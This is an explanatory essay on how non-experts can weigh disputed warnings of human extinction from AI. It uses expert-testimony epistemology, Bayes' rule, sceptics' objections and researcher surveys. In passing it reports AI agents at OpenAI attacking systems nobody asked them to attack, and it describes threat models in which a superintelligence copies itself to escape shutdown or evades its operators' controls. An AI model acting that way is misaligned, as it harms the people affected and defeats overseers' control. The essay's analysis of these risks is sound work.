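# Judging Warnings of Human Extinction from AI When Experts Disagree

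## The claim, its doubters and the problem of judging experts from outside

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Some of the people who build these systems think the danger is serious enough to slow their own work. Others in the field are sceptics, a word that covers at least three positions: that the risk is negligible, that nobody has given good evidence for it, or that it may exist but does not deserve priority over other problems. A legislator or voter deciding whom to believe usually cannot check the technical arguments and has to judge the people who make them.

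### What the warnings claim

In its simplest form, the claim is that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves, that these systems might pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that nobody could then stop them. This could happen without the machine hating anyone. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote that the makers of the first superintelligent machine might give it a mistaken goal, and that its intellectual advantage might let it destroy humanity in pursuit of that goal. He imagined someone asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the questioner in the process. In his better-known 2003 version, the machine's task is to make paper clips. Researchers call the gap between a system's aims and its makers' intentions "misalignment".

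Some warnings about AI and extinction are about people misusing AI, or about outcomes other than extinction. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* (September 2026) reports that many researchers see the danger in people who would use AI against their enemies, for instance to design a pathogen. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a person's estimate of existential risk should be at least as high as their estimate of extinction.

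The word "might" leaves the size of the risk open. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand and someone who puts it at one in three can both accept the claim as stated, so much of the dispute is about how likely extinction is.

### How the claim's standing changed, 2002 to 2026

The idea is much older than the field's interest in it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to raise its own intelligence would keep finding further improvements to make and would soon surpass any human. He called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recounted in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper from an institute focused on the danger. Only a few writers pursued the idea in the 2000s. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might end suddenly, behind misused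 nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited.

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, although some panelists wanted more research into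 what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. The panel's skepticism seems to have rested partly on the pace of AI research, which the chairs said AI scientists at the time openly found somewhat disappointing.

In 2014 Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence*. That August IEET, a technology-ethics institute, described one danger in the book, "perverse instantiation", in which a machine receives a harmless-looking goal and carries it out in a way its programmers would have hated. At about the same time, in a set of lecture slides called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman looked back at the panel he had co-chaired. In 2009, he wrote, the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck researchers as alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He credited the change to machines beginning to see and hear, the success of neural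 networks after many researchers had moved away from them, and investment by large companies on a new scale. He remarked that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks, which is some reason to discount the confidence of the 2009 panel. But the change he described was mainly that human-level AI looked closer. He found no consensus on what to do about it, and he did not report that his colleagues now expected a catastrophe.

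The warnings reached a wide public in 2023. An open letter in March called for a pause in AI development. In May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who led two of the main AI companies. Some people immediately suspected a sales pitch, and the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) included the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

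By 2026 much of the alarm came from inside the AI companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in an incident at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's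 Call to Slow AI Development* (2026), and Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* adds Hassabis.

Two days later President Trump wrote in a post that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" (NDTV, *SICK Conspiracy*). Speaking by phone to a technology conference that day, he conceded that "we have to be a little bit careful" (CBN, *Whole Thing Is a Hoax*). His adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but he still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

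The common claim that few people in the field take the idea seriously was fair in 2010, and the AAAI panel is good evidence for that. It is a poor description of 2026, when the heads of several leading companies and more than a thousand industry employees have signed warnings about losing control of AI. However, we can't tell from these signatures what proportion of the field agrees. Company heads are few and have products to sell, and we don't know how many of the employees' colleagues read the same text and declined to sign. Calling for a slower pace is also a weaker commitment than calling extinction likely.

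### The outsider and the two experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, stated precisely the problem this history leaves. He imagined a novice, here called an outsider, facing two people who claim expertise and contradict each other. The outsider has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to use as a test, so she cannot check the experts against what she already knows, as one physicist can check another. She also cannot settle the matter with the principle, held by some philosophers, that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. That principle would entitle her to believe either expert alone, but she cannot believe both.

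Goldman compared the outsider to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman asked whether an outsider can run similar checks on people who claim expert knowledge.

He first separated being an expert from having a reputation as one. For him, an expert has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, a substantial body of them, and the skill to work out true answers to new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. In *Experts*, a later survey of the topic, Grundmann points out that reputation is neither sufficient nor necessary for expertise, since there are charlatans and unrecognised geniuses. One of his examples is the phrenologist Franz Gall, who read character from the shape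 of the skull. Gall was never an expert on personality, because nobody can competently judge it that way.

Grundmann also thinks that having many true beliefs isn't enough to make someone an expert. Suppose Max knows no mathematics but has a brilliant friend who answers every question he passes on. Max will nearly always be right, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann thinks the best version of a rival definition is that an expert has more evidence than most people and reasons from it better. An outsider who counts the people on each side of a dispute may be counting some who, like Max, only repeat someone else's answers.

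Goldman also distinguishes people who know the answers to a field's main questions from those who know only its literature, meaning what the evidence is and who has argued what. He calls the second group experts in a weak sense. Plenty of people are experts on AI risk in this sense, but part of the disagreement is over whether anyone yet has a body of true answers about what machines more capable than people would do.

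### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things an outsider can look at, beginning with the experts' arguments. An outsider will not understand much of any expert's case, but can more easily follow how the experts respond to each other. Suppose two builders disagree about a crack in a wall. One answers every point the other raises, and the other never responds to those answers. The homeowner cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but still has some reason to think the first builder knows more. Goldman considers this evidence delicate, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses also look well informed.

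Another source of evidence is agreement from other experts. He gives the cautionary example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once an outsider has heard the guru, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are, just as a rumour gains no support when another person repeats it.

Most patients choosing between two surgeons ask where each one trained, and so rely on appraisals by third parties, which include formal credentials. Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. The people who award it certify that the candidate has learned the methods and facts they themselves consider fundamental. If they are wrong about the fundamentals, they certify candidates who have learned the same errors.

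Goldman cites figures from medicine to illustrate the problem of interests and biases. Researchers comparing published studies of new cancer drugs found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, and it does not prove that the company studies were wrong, since a company may choose to test only its most promising drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because an outsider then has no unbiased expert in the field to compare the others with.

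He thinks the last item, track record, may be the best. An ordinary person today cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, when many wrong answers were possible, probably knows the subject. But nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction. An outsider can check only the same people's nearer and smaller predictions, and then has to decide how far skill at those carries over.

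### Putting a number on testimony

An outsider who has gathered evidence of several kinds needs a way to combine it. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is one chance for against four chances against, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

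The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose one in five cars with a certain odd noise has a failing gearbox. This 20% is the base rate, which is how often claims of this kind turn out true before anyone examines the particular case. A mechanic examines one of these cars and says its gearbox is failing. If she says this about 90% of the cars with a failing gearbox and 30% of the cars without one, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Her diagnosis multiplies the odds by 3, from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 43%.

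If another mechanic, equally good, examines the car without knowing the first verdict and agrees, the odds triple again, to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If he merely repeats the first mechanic's note, he would have said the same thing whether or not the gearbox was sound, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. If the first mechanic instead earned a large fee from gearbox repairs, and reported a failing gearbox in 90% of the bad cars and 75% of the good ones, his ratio would be 1.2, and his verdict alone would raise the owner's 20% only to about 23%. Even if he were sincere, his verdict would be weak evidence because he would probably have given it even if the gearbox were sound.

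Two outsiders can hear the same experts, weigh their testimony identically and still end far apart, because the starting point matters as much as the evidence. Testimony with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises an initial probability of one in a thousand to about 1%, and an initial probability of one in ten to about 53%.

Much of the dispute of September 2026 is about the denominator of the ratio, which is how probable the warnings would be if there were no danger. Sacks and his allies hold that the panic is manufactured. If they were right, the warnings would be about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the ratio would be close to 1, and an outsider should barely change their estimate of the danger. The same test applies to denials. Trump has made AI data centres central to his economic plans, as NDTV notes, so he has a reason to call the warnings a hoax whether or not they are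 sound.

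## What exactly sceptics reject

Sceptics about existential risk from AI disagree with one another on many points. One may think that machines far more capable than people are a fantasy, while another expects them within twenty years but trusts engineers to control them. Evidence against the first view may not affect the second. An outsider therefore needs to know which part of the claim a sceptic denies before deciding how much weight to give the denial.

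### Five parts of one claim

The usual warning breaks down into these parts:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. They will do it soon, within a few decades at most.
3. Such systems would be hard to control.
4. Losing control of them would kill everyone, or permanently take the future out of human hands.
5. The danger deserves priority now.

The first four are predictions, but the fifth is a judgement about what to do, which does not follow from them alone. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may still give it priority because the loss would be so large, while someone who puts it at 10% may think nobody yet knows how to do anything useful about it.

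Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) denies the first two parts. He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, such machines may be impossible, and making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects every assumption in the argument and argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping design a universal vaccine. Such a vaccine would be a real benefit, but it would not solve the problem of a system that its makers could not control. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that AI might surpass human intelligence and pose extreme risks. It denies only the fifth part, arguing that researchers have limited resources and other harms are more urgent.

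### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a list like this to estimate the risk from misaligned AI. He broke the case for worrying about it into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. He got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

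The table below does the same for two imaginary people, with invented figures. It leaves out the fifth part, which is not a prediction. It splits the third in two because a system can be hard to control without anyone losing control of it, for example if its makers keep it locked away.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far more capable AI is possible | 95% | 85% |
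| People build it within 30 years | 80% | 60% |
| It is hard to control | 70% | 50% |
| People lose control of it | 60% | 40% |
| The loss is fatal or permanent | 70% | 50% |
| **All five** | **22%** | **5%** |

Ana and Ben never differ by more than 20 percentage points on any step, and neither would sound extreme when discussing a single step. But Ana's final estimate is more than four times Ben's. People can therefore disagree widely about the final figure without anyone being unreasonable about the steps.

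Chains like this can mislead badly. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail, gave him an even chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chances of surviving the later ones go up.

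The same can happen with AI. Suppose the five steps share a hidden cause, such as how well people can understand the systems they build. If understanding turns out to be poor, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it turns out to be good, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely will put each step, taken alone, at 50%, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%. The correct answer is about 30%, the average of 59% (0.9 to the fifth power) if understanding is poor and almost zero if it is good. Ana and Ben avoid this error only if they ask, at each step, how likely it is given that all the earlier steps have happened, which most people find hard to do.

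A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as separate ways the arrival of human-level AI could go badly. People might also lose influence gradually as firms and governments replace them with cheaper machines, even if no machine ever seizes power. If Ben gave these other routes an independent 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, his total would rise from 5% to about 8%. So a low product gives less reason to doubt the danger as a whole than to doubt the one route it covers.

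### Whether the machines are coming

Newport knows the AI companies would reply that they expect their models to take over the research and design better successors. He calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He is right about its age, since I. J. Good described it in that decade as an "intelligence explosion".

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful version of the doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. They assume that each gain in machine intelligence would make the next one at least as easy, but research usually gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as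 it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process can't run faster than its slowest part, so a machine that could design chips in an afternoon would still have to wait for someone to build the factory.

The best reply is that AI could also increase the number of researchers. A company can run thousands of copies of a trained model, which nobody could do with chip engineers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on which effect is larger, and past research done by people doesn't settle that. The warning also depends only on people building machines they can't control, which might happen through steady progress without an endless explosion.

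METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Newport's dismissal is now at least partly out of date, because AI does speed up the building of its successors. Thorstad's argument mostly still holds, because progress could double in speed once and then slow down as good ideas ran out.

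### AI as normal technology

The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case against treating AI as a coming superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades.

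They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, people's first attempts to use those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Narayanan illustrated the last stage with factories in a July keynote in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged the whole factory to take advantage of electric power, which can go wherever a machine needs it.

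Narayanan and Kapoor insist that they are not AI sceptics, but they reject parts of the claim. Narayanan listed existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" in a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. They consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it, partly because some tasks, such as predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can pass. They also deny the third part. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people can control AI even without giving it the right aims, and that controlling it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They think a machine that took instructions as literally as the one in the paper-clip story would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They therefore oppose drastic measures and prefer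 resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb many kinds of harm.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the writer Scott Alexander, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion and the claim that control without alignment is enough. The slow spread of AI through the economy does seem to give little reassurance about losing control of it, because the first user of a new model is the company that trained it, and that company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept a similar point about criminals. They wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence. An outsider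 can accept everything they say about jobs and still think they are wrong about safety, and they have said that this would be a coherent position.

Some of their claims about capabilities now look doubtful. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result makes the persuasion prediction look weak, although giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests.

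In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of human science, in which someone sees a connection between distant problems. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on LessWrong, had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. "Nowhere close" is no longer a good description. Narayanan could answer that he expected AI to do well wherever answers are easy to check, and that a computer can check a proof. He also has evidence of AI's limits. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 which reports that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In two case studies the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

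Their position has also moved a little. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In July 2026 Narayanan said people should take the possibility seriously, and that his framework holds "unless and until" something like it happens. He still doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would lead to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Testing a new drug, for instance, can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

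### Whether anyone could keep control

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects that AI will become very capable and that people will manage it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so safety measures can keep pace, and that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will hold a decisive lead for long. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, he expects each person's own AI assistant, at least as clever, to block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that people have found countermeasures to dangerous technologies throughout history.

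Koçak and her colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the problem of controlling AI is unsolvable in the long run. Yampolskiy says that guaranteeing safety forever would be like writing the most complex program ever made without a single error, then keeping it error-free for a century while it rewrites itself. The two men agree that extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI can do at present. They disagree about how suddenly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's historical examples are failures that people survived and learned from, but Yampolskiy replies that there is no second attempt after extinction.

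Both arguments have a gap. The record of countermeasures is a fair base rate for ordinary accidents, but it can't include a disaster that left nobody to record it. On the other side, we can't infer how likely failure is from the lack of a guarantee. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand forever, but most bridges stand. LeCun also expects safety to come from good design, whereas the leading companies are building language models whose inner workings they understand poorly. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on a different kind of AI. Even if his designs proved controllable, they wouldn't help if somebody else built an uncontrollable AI first.

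Koçak and colleagues ran the same comparison on a much larger scale. They used two language models to summarise what guests said about the risks and effects of AI in almost all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026. The models then broke each argument into premises and classified these as present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. A third model merged their answers. On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models paired each optimist's argument with each pessimist's, looked for premises that could not both be true, and picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved.

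| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagree mostly about how AI would behave and what will happen, and much less about what is true today or what would be good. The most common optimistic story was that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Another was that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists most often described a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. If the pattern is right, new evidence could in principle narrow the dispute, which would be much harder if the two sides wanted different things.

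However, the study may understate disagreement about values, because one host chose all the guests, and people who think the subject is a waste of time are probably less willing to discuss it for three hours. It covers the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from summaries that the models had written. The comparison shows where people disagree but doesn't establish who is right.

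A simpler argument about control is that people will have plenty of chances to stop dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice the machines misbehaving and turn them off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used statements from the press to reconstruct this and two other popular objections, each as a list of premises leading to a conclusion. They then assessed whether the premises were true and the conclusion followed.

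Swoboda and colleagues see little hope of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. By definition, they argue, it would plan and persuade far better than people do, so it could copy itself elsewhere before anyone switched it off. This argument works only against someone who grants that such a machine is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, so for them it assumes the point in dispute. Swoboda and colleagues think choosing not to build it is more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise the dangerous moment or agree to stop. As evidence, they note that no leading company joined the pause requested in the open letter of March 2023.

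That evidence is now dated. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training on its model GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks in 2026, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Pinker's defenders can now cite these delays, though they were short and voluntary, and both companies still intend to build stronger systems.

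The second objection Swoboda and colleagues consider is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice, so it is enough to work on those failings. They answer that this is either false or empty. Several research groups could each behave responsibly and still create a danger together. If that also counts as a human failing, then so does every accident with any technology, and the advice to reduce human failings is too general to act on.

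### Could anything count against the claim?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, objects to the whole claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he called it unscientific, and asked what the testable hypothesis was and what observation would prove it false. He also argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so expecting it to want anything is a category error.

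Andreessen has a point about some versions of the warning. If a person says that misbehaving AI shows the danger, and that well-behaved AI is only hiding its intentions, then both observations have a likelihood ratio of 1 and neither should change anyone's mind. The best reply is that parts of the claim can be tested even though extinction itself can't. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing capable AI agents evade their operators' controls by some date if the danger is real, and a 40% chance if it is not. Seeing this happen doubles the odds that the danger is real, which raises an initial probability of 10% to 18%. If the date passes without it happening, the ratio is 20 ÷ 60, or one third, and the 10% falls to under 4%. Andreessen's complaint is fair when the person giving the warning won't name any observation of this kind.

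The same test applies to his own side, which needs to list the observations that would count against "people will stay in control." The unprompted attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 should count somewhat against the view that software does only what its owners want. They probably shouldn't count for much, since software also misbehaves in worlds where people learn to manage it. A system can pursue a goal very persistently whether or not it has desires, so wanting is not really the issue either.

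### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the best-known critics of the AI industry, object mainly to the fifth part. When the 2023 letter called for a pause, they and others answered that it ignored the misuse of AI that was already happening and dwelt on hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express. Gebru has described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, which partly questions their motives. Bender maintained her view in *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna. Other critics also doubt the extinction claim itself, which is a separate objection because even a well-founded warning could distract from more important things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in a 2024 interview that the claim was very unlikely and speculative, and that it takes attention from more important things.

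"Hypothetical" was a fair word in 2023. Amodei himself says that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Extinction is still hypothetical, but the OpenAI incident suggests that models now have some of the abilities that the warnings assumed.

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument too. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' public statements and legislation towards the future. They found little evidence that the talk has any of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it probably explains the rise in worry as well. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the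 one about catastrophic risk. These examples are well chosen, but they can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the paper's seven authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

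This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a reader who starts to fear extinction stops caring about biased software. But reading a few headlines is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. The evidence also doesn't show whether institutions neglect one risk when they attend to another. A parliament has limited time, and a foundation that pays for research on losing control of AI can't spend the same money on privacy. Gebru's charge is mainly about companies and governments, and nobody can test it by asking the public how worried they are.

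Critics can also grant that the danger may be real one day and still object to acting now. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, takes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay the point that anything people do today about superintelligence will turn out to be misdirected. This is plausible for detailed rules about machines that nobody has seen, but less convincing for measures that would be useful on almost any view, such as letting outside evaluators test new models. Windows on Theory raises the harder problem that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to governments and a few trusted companies might keep them from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in those governments and companies.

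## What surveys of AI researchers show and miss

In the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI, about half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These answers suggest that the field does not dismiss the danger, but nine in ten of those who received an invitation did not reply. And when a team at University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

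### How to tell whether a field dismisses a danger

An open letter collects only the names of people who agree with it, and interviews have a similar weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a 2026 video series in which twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies discuss the danger. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, concedes that the twelve are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to appear were mostly people with something to say.

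A useful survey goes to everyone on a list of the field's members, including those who have never mentioned the subject in public. It also needs a question that people who dismiss the danger would answer differently from people who take it seriously. Asking for a probability works fairly well, since someone who dismisses the danger should give a figure close to zero.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has led such a survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the last two rounds, her group wrote to every researcher it could reach who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and kept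 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or something comparable, the median estimate was 10%, meaning that at least half the respondents gave that figure or more. The mean was 18.3%.

The group asked about extinction in three slightly different ways. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. This must be the survey behind figures that the writer Richard Hanania cited in September 2026. He reported that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three quarters gave 25% or less, and he dated the survey to December 2024. He concluded that "the field can't agree on anything". That is fair as a comment on which number to believe, but the answers are more informative about whether the field dismisses the danger, since only roughly a quarter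 of respondents came close to dismissing it.

The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, the median would be 10% and the mean 18.2%, very close to the real survey's figures. A journalist can make the same results sound more or less frightening by choosing which of the two to quote.

The median on the general question was 5% in 2023, so it doubled to 10% in about a year. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. People like round numbers, so few are likely to answer 6% or 8%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The reply rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

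The researchers at AI Impacts think the survey also under-represents employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The survey predates the events of 2026, including the attacks by OpenAI's agents, so researchers' opinions may have changed since.

### Four questions about the same danger

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents. Each person who reached the extinction questions saw one of three versions, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. For this one, they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

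| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" results, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Taken together, these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the people who saw the narrower question gave higher figures, as happened in 2022. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people saw the two versions. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording is the most likely reason for the gap. Perhaps the mention of control brought a particular scenario to mind, which made extinction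 seem more likely.

The fourth question had the lowest mean answer, though it should have had the highest, since it assumes that the machines exist and also covers other disasters. Dividing 100% among several outcomes probably reminded people of the good and middling ones.

We therefore shouldn't treat 5% as accurate to within a percentage point or two. The four questions support the looser claim that the typical respondent gave the danger a probability of at least a few percent, however AI Impacts asked about it.

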